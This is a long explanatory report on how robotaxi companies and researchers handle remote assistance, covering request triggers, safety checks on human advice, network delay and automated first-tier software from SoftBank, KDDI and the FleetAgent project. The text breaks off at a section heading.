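# Tiered remote supervision of robotaxi fleets: automated first response, human escalation and the number of operators needed

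## Why driverless taxis need remote help

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software in the car, with no human driver on board. The company that runs the fleet keeps a remote centre whose staff help when the software cannot resolve a situation. Those staff cost money, so the business depends partly on how many cars each of them can support. One way to raise that number is to have a program outside the car take each call for help first, settle what it can and pass the rest to a person. Human help is already routine, but the automated first response exists mainly in trials and research prototypes.

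Construction equipment can block a lane without warning, and the road crew can spray temporary lines that lead traffic onto the shoulder, where cars may not normally drive. Darcyne Foldenauer, director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, describes this case in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. The car can detect the equipment, read the lines and recognise that they conflict with the usual rule about the shoulder, but it cannot decide whether they override that rule. It sends its camera images and other sensor data to the remote centre, where a person looks at them and replies that the shoulder is acceptable. The car then drives itself along the lines and past the equipment, with no remote steering.

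Without that reply, the car might sit there until an employee drove out to move it, and the company uses remote help mainly to avoid such trips.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, expects such cases to continue. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) argues that machine-learned driving software is weakest in rare situations missing from its training data, and that newer models will cover more of these situations but not all of them soon. Even an acceptably safe car will sometimes strand itself, because stopping is the safe thing to do. Driving software is improving fast, so this forecast may prove wrong, but it fits current practice. All seven companies that US senator Edward Markey's office questioned in 2026 relied on remote staff.

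### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task covers what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, recognising what is on the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and using the lights and horn. It does not include choosing the destination. Robotaxis are Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, which means the ADS does all the driving, but only under the conditions its makers designed it for, such as a certain part of a city or certain weather.

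When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS of a Level 4 car must itself also bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Ideally the car stops in a parking space or at the roadside, but it can also stop in its lane, since SAE International allows the manner of stopping to vary with the failure and the surroundings. A car stopped in its lane meets the definition but still blocks the road. In its best practice on remote assistance, AVSC (2023) uses the term "triggers" for conditions that exceed what the ADS can handle and may prompt it to request help.

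Remote assistance is information or advice given to the car from a distance while the ADS continues driving. SAE International adds that an event must prompt the assistance and that its purpose is to let the trip continue. The standard gives two examples. In one, a car reaches unannounced roadworks, and a person gives it a new path around them. In the other, a car stops in front of an object that looks too big to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Sending the car to its next customer is dispatching, not remote assistance, even when the same employee does both jobs.

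In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Video lag matters much more here, because the person is reacting to traffic that has already moved. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the 2026 report on those seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. Nearly all the companies told the office that their staff do not drive the cars, but Tesla's staff can do so at up to 10 miles per hour.

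The SAE definition requires the adviser to be human, so it excludes a program that tells the car the bag is empty, even though the advice and the car's role would be the same. The looser definition from Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), requires only that information or advice come from beyond line of sight, and drops the "remote operator" specified in its 2022 version. The looser definition is more useful where software and people share the work.

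### Watching and answering

People with the same job title in a remote centre may do quite different work. Some watch cars continuously for trouble, while others look at a car only when it sends a request. SAE International makes the same distinction for people in the driver's seat, noting that someone who hears a telephone ring has not necessarily been monitoring the telephone.

The number of vehicles one operator can handle depends heavily on whether the operator watches the cars continuously or only answers their requests. Each additional car takes some of a watching operator's attention even when nothing happens to it, while an operator who only answers requests spends no time on cars that are running smoothly. Suppose, using invented figures, that each car sends one request every two hours and each request takes an operator two minutes. Each car then needs one minute of operator time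 per hour, so one operator could handle at most sixty cars. The practical number is lower because requests can overlap. If better driving software halved the number of requests, the maximum would rise to 120. The same improvement would help a watching operator much less, because the cars still have to be watched between requests. A company's reported ratio of vehicles to operators therefore means little unless one knows which job its operators do.

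Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, gathered the tasks of a control centre from the research literature and assigned fleet supervision and vehicle assistance to different people. Their "fleet manager" monitors many vehicles and makes no safety-critical driving decisions, while their "remote operator" deals with one vehicle at a time. Wolf and colleagues separate the roles because of mental load, citing earlier work arguing that nobody can build up a picture of one car's surroundings and oversee a whole fleet at once. They also prefer that assistance begin with a request from the vehicle rather than with an operator spotting something.

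Remote staff who only answer requests, however, won't notice a car that has misread the scene and sends no request. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen this way, and mentions two companies whose cars drove into freshly poured concrete. Staff who answer requests also can't rescue a car in the middle of an emergency. Koopman roughly estimates that someone new to a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it, and most collisions are over long before that. The arrangement works only if the ADS reliably detects when it needs help and can keep the car safe until someone answers.

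### Five tiers

A request for help can pass through several tiers. Escalation means passing it to the next tier, either from software to a person or from one person to a more qualified one. The blocked-lane example shows what each tier would contribute.

| Tier | Part in the blocked-lane case | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The car itself | The ADS detects the obstruction, looks for a permitted way past and sends a request if it finds none | Daily |
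| Automated first tier | Software outside the ADS answers the request, or sorts it and passes it on | Mostly trials and research prototypes |
| General operator | A person studies the images and confirms or suggests a path | Daily |
| Specialist | A person with more training or authority takes over, for instance if there has been a collision at the site | In use, though companies divide the work differently |
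| Staff in the field | An employee travels to the car and drives it away or has it towed | Daily |

The automated first tier is separate from the ADS, though both are software and both reduce the work left for people. A better ADS sends fewer requests. The first tier doesn't change that number but settles some of the requests before they reach a person, and the share it settles is its closure rate.

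Requests will not always pass through the tiers in order. A car with a flat tyre needs someone in the field even if remote advice is available, and a collision should go straight to the people trained to handle it. In the less sequential framework of Wolf and colleagues, the fleet manager takes emergency calls and forwards driving problems to the remote operator. If remote support fails, a "field operator" goes out to drive the car manually until the automation can resume, or to remove it.

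Remote assistance in the human tiers is now an established enough job to have its own training guidance. AVSC (2026) published a best practice in August that covers remote assistants' qualification, recurrent and remedial training, screen design and well-being at work.

### The size of the fleets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to reporting by the news site Semafor cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gives a figure of 4,000 to 4,500 cars across 15 US metropolitan areas. Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

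Two Chinese companies publish robotaxi counts in their stock-exchange filings. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) lists more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, in a Level 4 fleet of about 4,100 that also includes buses and street sweepers. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives distance but no fleet count for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Its cars drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter, or some 370,000 a day. Tesla's fleet is much smaller. A crowdsourced tracker recorded 54 of its cars working in Austin without a safety monitor over two weeks in August, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

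At these fleet sizes, the ratio of operators to cars matters a good deal. For illustration, a company with 20,000 cars in service at once would need 500 operators on duty if it had one for every 40 cars, and 250 if it had one for every 80. Outsiders cannot work out the true load, because fleet counts are public but request rates are not. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff step in.

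### Assistants or drivers

The companies insist on calling this work "assistance" because, they argue, the ADS drives at all times and treats what the remote person sends as advice. Waymo told the senator's office that its ADS can reject a suggestion. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the office that its car would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk. By their account, a bad answer can at most cause a delay.

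Koopman used to explain the idea in much the same terms. Speaking to AutoVision News about the 2023 best practice, Koopman said that the document leaves the vehicle fully responsible for safe operation, and that frequent calls for help might be a concern for costs but not for safety. Koopman's later essay is about what happens in practice, and it is much less reassuring. In San Francisco, a Waymo assistant told a car that a red traffic light was green. The car entered the intersection, leading to a mishap involving a vehicle that was crossing on green. Nobody was seriously injured. Koopman asks what the assistant was doing, if not driving. Koopman sees a spectrum between driving and assisting, but would for now classify all remote assistance that involves vehicle motion as driving.

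In a second such case, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this case to dispute the companies' assurance that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Two incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the check can fail.

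On wording alone, the SAE International standard supports the companies' view that remote assistants are not drivers. It defines a driver as someone who performs part or all of the driving task in real time, and it expressly excludes people who only supply information for the ADS to act on, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. Yet the standard also makes recognising and classifying objects part of the driving task, and the assistant who identifies the empty bag is surely doing some of that. The standard still classes this work as assistance because the ADS carries out the driving. That classification is reasonable for engineering, but it does not settle who is legally to blame for the red light, and the standard states that "driver" may have a different meaning in law.

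Whether remote workers are called drivers or assistants matters in practice, because drivers need licences. Half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. Koopman insists on calling them drivers but does not want poorly protected remote workers blamed for every crash, and asks for rules that give the companies a reason to care about safe outcomes. With an automated first tier, software could misreport a red light to a car as green, as a person did, but neither term would apply to the software because the SAE vocabulary defines both drivers and remote assistants as human.

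## How a car asks for help and checks the answer

Whether remote staff only assist, as the companies claim, depends on what happens between a car's request and its next movement. Seven companies questioned by Senator Markey, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described this process in letters to him in early 2026. The letters differ in detail, but in all of them, as in the blocked-lane example, the car sends a request and a person replies. The ADS then checks the reply against the car's current surroundings, and the car moves, waits or refuses.

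Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, gives the fullest example. One of its cars reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops safely, and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a plan for getting through. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to pass a blockage without waiting for the traffic to clear. Before moving, the ADS checks the planned path again. If an object has appeared there, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested.

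### What starts a request

Motional's remote staff step in when a car stops and does not start again. According to *Smart Choices*, an undated company article, something may be blocking a sensor, or the only way forward may require breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a lane divider. Product manager Obinna Asinugo says in the article that, most often, the software has several options and cannot choose one.

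Other triggers follow a fixed rule. *Vehicle Control and Guidance* (Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from Zoox, describes software that requests guidance when it identifies a scene that violates an operating constraint, meaning a limit on how the car may operate. The simplest rule is a timer. The research prototype in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) requests help once the car has stood still for 25 seconds. Le Large and colleagues suggest that the wait could be longer near a traffic light or in a jam, where standing still is normal. A timer works even if the software cannot identify why the car is stuck, but the passenger has to wait 25 seconds before the car requests help.

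None of these triggers fires when a car misreads the scene and drives on. People outside the car may also need help that nothing prompts its software to request. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) points to the limits of remote supervision when the public needs someone to intervene urgently.

After a car sends a request, software assigns it to a person. Waymo matches each request with a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of task. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will. The person doesn't know what happened before the request, so the tools have to provide that context. According to Waymo's blog post *Fleet response* (2024), an agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video. Zoox's staff also see what the ADS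 plans to do next, which helps them judge whether it has interpreted the scene correctly.

### Kinds of answer

Sometimes the car only needs a fact. When traffic cones at a construction site are oddly arranged, a Waymo car may ask which lane they are meant to close. The agent answers, and the ADS works out the route. Some of Waymo's requests are unrelated to driving, such as asking whether the cabin is clean or someone is still inside.

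In other cases the car proposes a plan for a person to approve. May Mobility, a robotaxi company, lets its agents approve driving choices proposed by the car that fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. A car may also offer several plans for the agent to choose from, as Motional's do. The agent then has to compare the plans as well as look for reasons to reject them.

A drawn path gives the person the most influence. Waymo's agents can tell the car to use a particular lane, and in the most complex scenes they can propose a path for it to consider. In the Zoox patent application, the path specifies positions the car should pass through (waypoints) and the direction it should face at each one.

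Some commands go further than advice. Tesla's operators can move a car a short distance forward or back at low speed, and they may drive it remotely as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told the senator in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

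### What the car can check

Motional's cars refuse any suggestion that breaks driving rules, such as mounting a kerb or cutting across a parking lot. They also recheck their surroundings just before moving, because a pedestrian may have stepped into the road while the agent was drawing. If so, the agent and the software look for another solution. May Mobility's ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

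A delay does not necessarily mean that the advice was wrong. In its letter, Waymo describes a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the assistant proposes merging again, and the car merges. Waymo tells the senator that it tests the ADS's ability to refuse unsafe paths with every software release.

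These checks work best against things the sensors can detect, like the cyclist. They are much weaker when the agent supplies a fact, because the car's software could not establish that fact confidently, which is why it asked. If the agent says that the cones close the left lane when they close the right, the car's cameras may show nothing to contradict it. The car can then follow bad advice without failing any collision check, as the Waymo car that passed the stopped school bus seems to have done. A one-word reply can therefore be riskier than a drawn path, although it looks like a smaller intervention.

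A stricter check can leave a car stuck. Le Large and colleagues simulated a car that stops because it mistakes a smoking manhole cover for a solid obstacle. The remote operator can see that it is safe to drive over, but a check that blocked every movement into a perceived obstacle would keep the car there indefinitely. Tener and Lanir (2025) suggest in *Guiding, not Driving* that a remote operator should be able to override a logical constraint, such as a solid lane line, but not a physical obstacle, such as a wall. This rule is sensible, but it relies on the car to distinguish between the two, which it fails to do with the manhole cover. Outsiders cannot tell how the companies resolve this, because Waymo, for one, withheld its system boundaries from the senator as confidential.

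### Requests the car settles itself

Waymo told the senator that its cars may request help even when the ADS can confidently proceed, which it calls a safety redundancy. The car continues to assess the scene while it waits, and often it no longer needs help because the truck ahead moves off or a better view shows which lane is open. According to the letter, the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

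Asking early saves the passenger time. If an answer takes ten seconds and the car sends its request ten seconds before it would have to stop, it may not have to stop. Asking early also means more requests, many of which turn out to be unnecessary.

A raw count of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much a fleet depends on people. Suppose two fleets each need human advice 20 times a day. Cars in one fleet ask only when they are stuck, so they send 20 requests. Cars in the other ask as soon as a scene becomes unclear, so they send 100 requests but resolve 80 of them themselves. The second fleet sends five times as many requests but needs no more advice. A company could also lower its count by making its cars wait longer before asking, without improving their driving.

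In 2023, The New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the figure described how often cars started a session, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. The cars often started one before they were certain to need help, and many sessions were confirmations that took seconds. Vogt also said that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban areas, according to Gizmodo. The share of time is more useful here than the number of sessions because it is closer to what the company has to staff.

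An operator can spend time on a request even if the car later withdraws it. Vogt said that Cruise's cars resolved many requests "before the human even looks at things", while Waymo says only that its cars usually resolve requests before the agent answers. By then the agent may have opened the request and begun studying the video. In the invented fleet with 100 requests, suppose each of the 20 answers takes 30 seconds, or ten minutes in total. If agents also spent ten seconds on each of 40 of the 80 withdrawn requests, that would add 400 seconds, making their workload two-thirds higher than the time spent on answers alone.

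A car does not always settle its own request while it waits. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in robotaxis, that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they may proceed. The car then waits for the reply. These requests need a person every time, which an average over all requests can hide.

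The commission uses a narrower measure, the "stoppage event", which is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. This excludes the quick confirmations, but Waymo objects that one cannot always tell whether the help was necessary without expert review of each stop. Senator Markey asked for a more revealing figure, the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan, but none of the letters includes it. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no figure.

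Requests that the ADS settles on board do not count towards the closure rate of an automated first tier.

Motional is unusual in giving figures on the subject of its requests. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, a drop the company attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. It also trains its software on paths that agents have reviewed, so that the software may handle similar scenes alone.

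Motional's letter gives only these shares, though, not totals. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them about static obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, a fall in the static-obstacle share to 6% would leave about 11 interactions in all, fewer than one of them about a static obstacle. If the 90 stayed constant instead, the total would have grown to 1,500. Something closer to the first case is more plausible because the software has improved, but the percentages alone cannot confirm it. Either way, the agents' work has changed a great deal, so a handling time measured in 2022 would be a poor guide to staffing now.

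### Network delay and response time

Senator Edward J. Markey asked companies how long it takes from a request until a person begins to deal with it, and from that person's action until the car carries out the instruction. The companies that gave precise figures mostly reported how long a message takes to travel between the car and the centre instead. His office collected these network delays from the companies' letters and follow-up correspondence.

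| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for those abroad | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to centre, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Waymo reported medians, although the senator's office calls them averages. Half of Waymo's messages therefore take longer than the reported figures, which don't show how much longer the slowest ones take.

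Waymo and the office also disagree about the effect of distance. Waymo points out that its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that the delay to the centres abroad is two-thirds higher. Both are correct, but the difference is only a tenth of a second each way. Waymo's letter puts the average time from request to answer, including the agent's review, at "a matter of seconds". If that were ten seconds, moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would shorten it by 2%. Waymo's public statement *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the connection to the blink of an eye, but this describes only the network delay, not the passenger's full wait.

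Motional wants its agents to help within seconds, so passengers may not notice, but accepts that a tricky scene may require the car to stop for a minute. Agents spend most of that time understanding the scene and choosing an answer.

The senator's office worries about a car that is suddenly in danger, when milliseconds matter. Waymo says requests for help are not designed for avoiding collisions, which the ADS handles alone. On network delay, Waymo has the stronger argument, because even with an instant connection a person would need seconds to understand the scene. But this also means that the reply always describes a scene that is several seconds old. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about three metres in 250 milliseconds and about 67 metres in five seconds, so the final check before moving matters more than a faster network. It also helps that Motional's cars are usually standing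 still or moving very slowly when they receive advice.

### When the connection fails

Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds to a request, whatever the reason. The truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox's can also pull over without remote help. If a whole centre fails, Waymo's system reassigns its work to another centre.

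If a Motional car loses its connection during a support session, it moves to a safe position or stays in one, then stops. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), the company may also ground vehicles, individually or as a group, if connectivity is poor.

The senator's office argues that these precautions show the cars rely on people after all, because a car that stops when it loses contact cannot finish its trip alone. The office also notes that the plan assumes the car can reach a minimal risk condition without guidance. That assumption is reasonable for a car that loses its connection on an open road, but weaker for one that has already asked for help because something blocks its way, since it may have nowhere to go. The blocked car can stop safely in its lane, but it will obstruct traffic until the connection returns or an employee arrives.

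### Interfaces from research

Researchers have tried to make the exchange between person and car quicker and less prone to error. Le Large and colleagues distinguish three ways to help a car plan its path. In trajectory guidance, the operator sets the path and speed. In waypoint guidance, the operator marks points and the car's planner works out the rest. In collaborative planning, the operator changes the limits the planner works within, and the car proposes a new path. They chose collaborative planning, citing an earlier comparison by Brecht and colleagues in which it required less mental effort, reduced the risk from operators' mistakes and worked better over an unstable network.

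Their prototype uses an arbitration graph, a hierarchy of driving behaviours such as following a lane. Each behaviour is available only under a set condition, and the software selects among the available ones by priority or cost. Le Large and colleagues added remote help as another behaviour and gave it the highest priority. It becomes available after the 25-second standstill and stays active until the operator hands control back. The main advantage for engineers is that they don't need to change the existing planning software.

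The planner computes a path that balances making progress along a reference line against straying from it. Every step of the plan must keep the car between a left and a right boundary and no farther than a stopping point (θ ≤ θ_stop, where θ is the distance along the line). For the smoking manhole cover, the operator moves θ_stop beyond the perceived obstacle. In a second scenario, a concrete barrier blocks the lane and solid lines forbid a lane change, so the operator draws an area on the shoulder, which the software adds to the permitted corridor. In both cases the planner proposes a path within the new limits, and the car does not move until the operator approves it.

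In the simulated manhole run, the car stopped after 6 seconds and requested help at 31 seconds. The operator sent the new limit at 57 seconds, approved the path at 61 and handed control back at 78, so the request occupied the operator for 47 seconds. Le Large and colleagues ran only two simulated scenarios and no user study, so the timings illustrate the process but do not predict how fast trained staff would work.

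Tener and Lanir, at the University of Haifa, designed a tablet interface based on commands such as "Bypass from Left". They assume that the car can usually identify why it has stopped, so the software can offer commands suited to that problem. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator can search a complete list of commands. The operator can also draw a route on the tablet or mark an object, for instance to indicate that an apparent falling rock is a plastic bag.

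Fourteen people tested a click-through prototype of 175 screens. Twelve had extensive experience of operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and two had helped develop such systems. In video calls lasting 90 minutes on average, they worked through three scenes: police blocking the road, a static obstacle, and a merge into heavy traffic. The prototype scored 2.775 for usability on a scale from 1 (best) to 7, close to the benchmark of 2.82 from earlier studies. It did better than the benchmark on usefulness but worse on the quality of its information. On a separate scale from −2 to 2, participants rated its usefulness at 0.885 and their satisfaction at 1.053.

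All but one of the participants considered such commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a car. One estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would need remote driving. For the merge into heavy traffic, four preferred a steering wheel and pedals because they wanted the car to react at once if, for example, a motorcycle appeared. Some were unsure whether "Progress Slowly" meant that the car would move a fixed distance or keep going until someone stopped it. Another participant objected that drawing a route creates "something static in a dynamic world".

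It is encouraging that the participants liked the interface, but this is weak evidence of performance. They could not judge the speed of other vehicles from the static screens, and the prototype covered few of the things that can go wrong. Some tended to prefer controls they already knew, so they may have favoured steering wheels more than newly trained staff would.

Neither study establishes whether guidance takes less of an operator's time than remote driving. Tener and Lanir note that it may not, because someone may have to watch the car carry out the command. Le Large and colleagues require the operator to watch, because the operator has taken the car beyond its normal limits. Watching took 17 of the 47 seconds in their manhole run. But Waymo's agents return to the pool once they have delivered their advice and the car proceeds. In the one manhole run, an operator who left at the moment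 of approval would have been busy for 30 seconds, about a third less. Tener and Lanir suggest that the operator could start on the next request while still monitoring the first, but they have not tested this.

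## Software that answers or sorts requests before a person sees them

In today's fleets, a request that the car does not resolve on its own goes to a person. An automated first tier could answer the request, rank the waiting cars by urgency, or summarise the scene so that an operator understands it faster.

In the blocked-lane example, an answering program would tell the car to follow the temporary lines onto the shoulder. A ranking program would move the car up or down the queue without answering its request. A summarising program would show the operator a short text, such as "roadworks ahead, temporary lines lead onto the shoulder", and the operator would still choose the reply.

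| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who chooses the reply | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | Images and data from the car that needs help | An instruction or advice for the car | The program, subject to the car's own checks | The car makes a wrong move or stays stuck |
| Ranking | Alerts, images and data from several cars | An order of priority or an urgency score | A person | An urgent case waits behind a trivial one |
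| Summarising | Images or data from one car | A description, often with a suggested action | A person | The operator starts with a wrong idea of the scene |

Only software that answers requests can settle them without a person, so ranking and summarising don't add to the closure rate. Ranking changes which car waits but doesn't change the amount of work. Summarising may shorten the handling time, provided the operator doesn't recheck everything in the video.

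Software that ranks or summarises requests is safer than software that answers them, because a person still chooses the reply. However, this protects only the cars that the person looks at. An operator with ten cars in the queue opens the one at the top while the other nine wait. If one of those nine is standing on a railway crossing and the program has ranked it eighth, the operator may not find out in time.

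### Answering: SoftBank's traffic model

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, has come closest to building a program that answers requests. In November 2024 SoftBank (2024) announced a "traffic understanding multimodal AI". The car sends footage from its forward-facing camera over a 5G network, and the model receives it with a text prompt about current traffic conditions. The model then describes the traffic and its risks and recommends an action. SoftBank trained it on Japanese traffic manuals and regulations, ordinary driving scenes, and hard-to-predict dangers with suitable responses to them. The model runs on edge servers, which are computers inside the phone network and close to the cars, so the video travels a shorter distance than it would to a remote data centre.

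The company had begun a field trial a month earlier on a Keio University campus in Fujisawa, near Tokyo. In one scene, a vehicle was standing in front of a crosswalk without traffic lights. Japanese rules require an approaching driver to stop completely before going past, because the standing vehicle may hide a pedestrian. As the test car approached, the model generated an instruction to stop completely because someone might suddenly appear.

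SoftBank's announcement gives two accounts of who sends such instructions. In the system overview, remote operators instruct the car using the model's text, and the "ultimate goal" is for the model to instruct the car directly, making the operation fully unmanned. In the description of the crosswalk trial, the model already instructs the car directly. A follow-up article by SoftBank (2024) describes the model as support for human operators, who may react too late because they are watching several vehicles. SoftBank most likely tried direct instruction on the campus while people still made the decisions elsewhere.

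In a 2025 trial, SoftBank and Keio's Omae Laboratory tested a scene with an obstacle at a crosswalk (SoftBank, 2025). The traffic model generated a stop instruction, a second program sent it to the car, and the car stopped safely in front of the obstacle. According to SoftBank, the edge server delivered the instruction with little delay, and the car stopped more safely than in runs without that server. The company did not publish the delay in milliseconds, the number of runs or the number of false alarms. The trial shows that the chain from camera to model to brakes can work, but not how often it would fail.

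In another part of the same trial, the engineers disabled some functions of the ADS while the car was going round a curve. A perception program on the edge server identified obstacles and the road surface from the camera footage and sent the results back. The ADS used them to plan a path to a safe stopping place instead of stopping immediately on the curve. This could help a damaged car reach a better minimal risk condition, but the server substituted for the car's own perception rather than advising it on what to do. SoftBank says the system supports only specific scenarios so far.

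The crosswalk trials also differed from a case where the car stops and asks for help. The model watched the road and intervened without a request, much as an operator who monitors cars continuously would. The rule about standing vehicles is also written down, and a better ADS could follow it without outside help.

It also matters that the instruction was to stop. If the model is wrong, the passenger loses some time and the driver behind may have to brake. A stranded car usually needs permission to go, for instance to cross a solid line or pass a dark traffic signal. Wrong permission can cause a collision, as it did when a Waymo assistant reported a red light as green. A program that is good at telling cars to stop can therefore do the easier task, but that task does less to get stranded cars moving.

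SoftBank's later work has focused more on the network than on the traffic model. In February 2026, SoftBank and the equipment maker Ericsson (2026) announced a successful proof of concept for robots and autonomous systems that draw on computing power in the network. AITRAS, the platform used in the 2025 trial, combines mobile base stations with AI servers. SoftBank planned to start building this network in 2026 and was considering a rollout across Japan that would include 100,000 5G base stations, according to 聯合新聞網's *軟銀衝新型高速通訊網 與輝達合作基地台系統*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on Japan's Nikkei. The intended uses include automated driving, factories and office buildings. Such a network would let an answering program run near the cars but would not improve its answers. Neither announcement describes a service in which the traffic model instructs robotaxis without a person.

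### Ranking: KDDI's agent

KDDI, a competitor of SoftBank, gives its software a smaller role. The Japanese news site マイナビニュース (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 KDDI announced an AI agent for remote monitoring of Level 4 vehicles. Japan requires a remotely monitored Level 4 service to have a designated supervisor who checks on the vehicles and deals with anything abnormal. KDDI wants one supervisor to cover many vehicles. This is hard when several have trouble at once, because the supervisor must understand each scene before choosing which to handle first.

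KDDI's agent starts its analysis when a vehicle or the monitoring system raises an alert. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, takes in the camera footage and other vehicle data. The agent then sets a priority for each vehicle and shows the supervisor a recommended response, such as calling the emergency services or sending staff to the site, along with its reasons. It sends nothing to the car. The supervisor checks the relevant video and data before deciding what to do.

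The agent continues its analysis after a vehicle stops and updates the priorities if the scene changes. Suppose three cars stop within a minute. Car A is blocking a busy lane, so the supervisor starts with it. Car B has stopped behind a delivery van, and car C is at the side of a quiet road with a sensor fault. B is next until the wind blows a sheet of plastic onto the road beside C, and other drivers begin to swerve around it. The supervisor is too busy with A to notice, and a queue ordered by arrival time would leave C last, so the agent should move C ahead of B.

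The ranking restores some of the monitoring that a centre gives up when its staff only answer requests, but it covers only vehicles that have already set off an alert. A car that drives into wet concrete without detecting a problem would not appear in the ranking unless the monitoring system caught the mistake.

Constant updating can also interrupt work on a case. If C moves to the top while the supervisor is halfway through A, they can either finish A or drop it and spend time understanding a new scene. Switching may be right if someone is in danger, but a list that reorders every few seconds could leave several cases half finished. KDDI will need a rule for when a change of priority justifies an interruption and when it should affect only which case the supervisor takes next.

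KDDI planned to begin trials in November at its Mobility Control Center. The trials would simulate many vehicles having trouble at once, and scenes that change after a vehicle has stopped, to test whether the agent's priorities and recommendations are useful. The announcement came before the trials, so it includes no accuracy figures. The most informative result would be how long urgent cases wait with and without the agent. Agreement between the agent and a panel of experts would be weaker evidence, since a supervisor with only two cars in the queue may hardly need a ranking.

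The control centre already handles real vehicles. In July 2025 KDDI rehearsed a full response for an automated truck on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, from detecting a fault to sending staff and moving the truck out of the way. Since October 2026 it has been monitoring an automated bus route in Tsukuba. In November it formed a capital and business alliance with newmo, a Japanese company, to start a commercial robotaxi service in Sakai, near Osaka, in 2028, according to ケータイ Watch's *KDDIとnewmoが資本業務提携、大阪府堺市で2028年に自動運転タクシー商用化を目指す* (2026). KDDI hopes to put the agent into use from 2027. It developed the agent for Level 4 vehicles in general, but the Sakai service would be an obvious place to use it.

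### Summarising and scoring: FleetAgent

Neither Japanese company has published measurements of how good its model's judgements are. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for a program built by researchers from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs. The program writes a summary for the operator and gives each car an urgency score from 0 to 10. It sends no advice to the car. An operator who decides to help uses the centre's existing system.

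FleetAgent scores what each car is about to do without needing a request or an alert, and an operator can then look first at the cars with the highest scores. In principle, it could therefore flag a car that is making a mistake but has not requested help.

Peng and colleagues write the task as f(M, P) → (L, i). The car's own software computes M, a description of the scene, and P, the path the car plans to take. The outputs are L, the text that describes the scene and explains and evaluates the plan for the operator, and i, the urgency score.

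#### The messages

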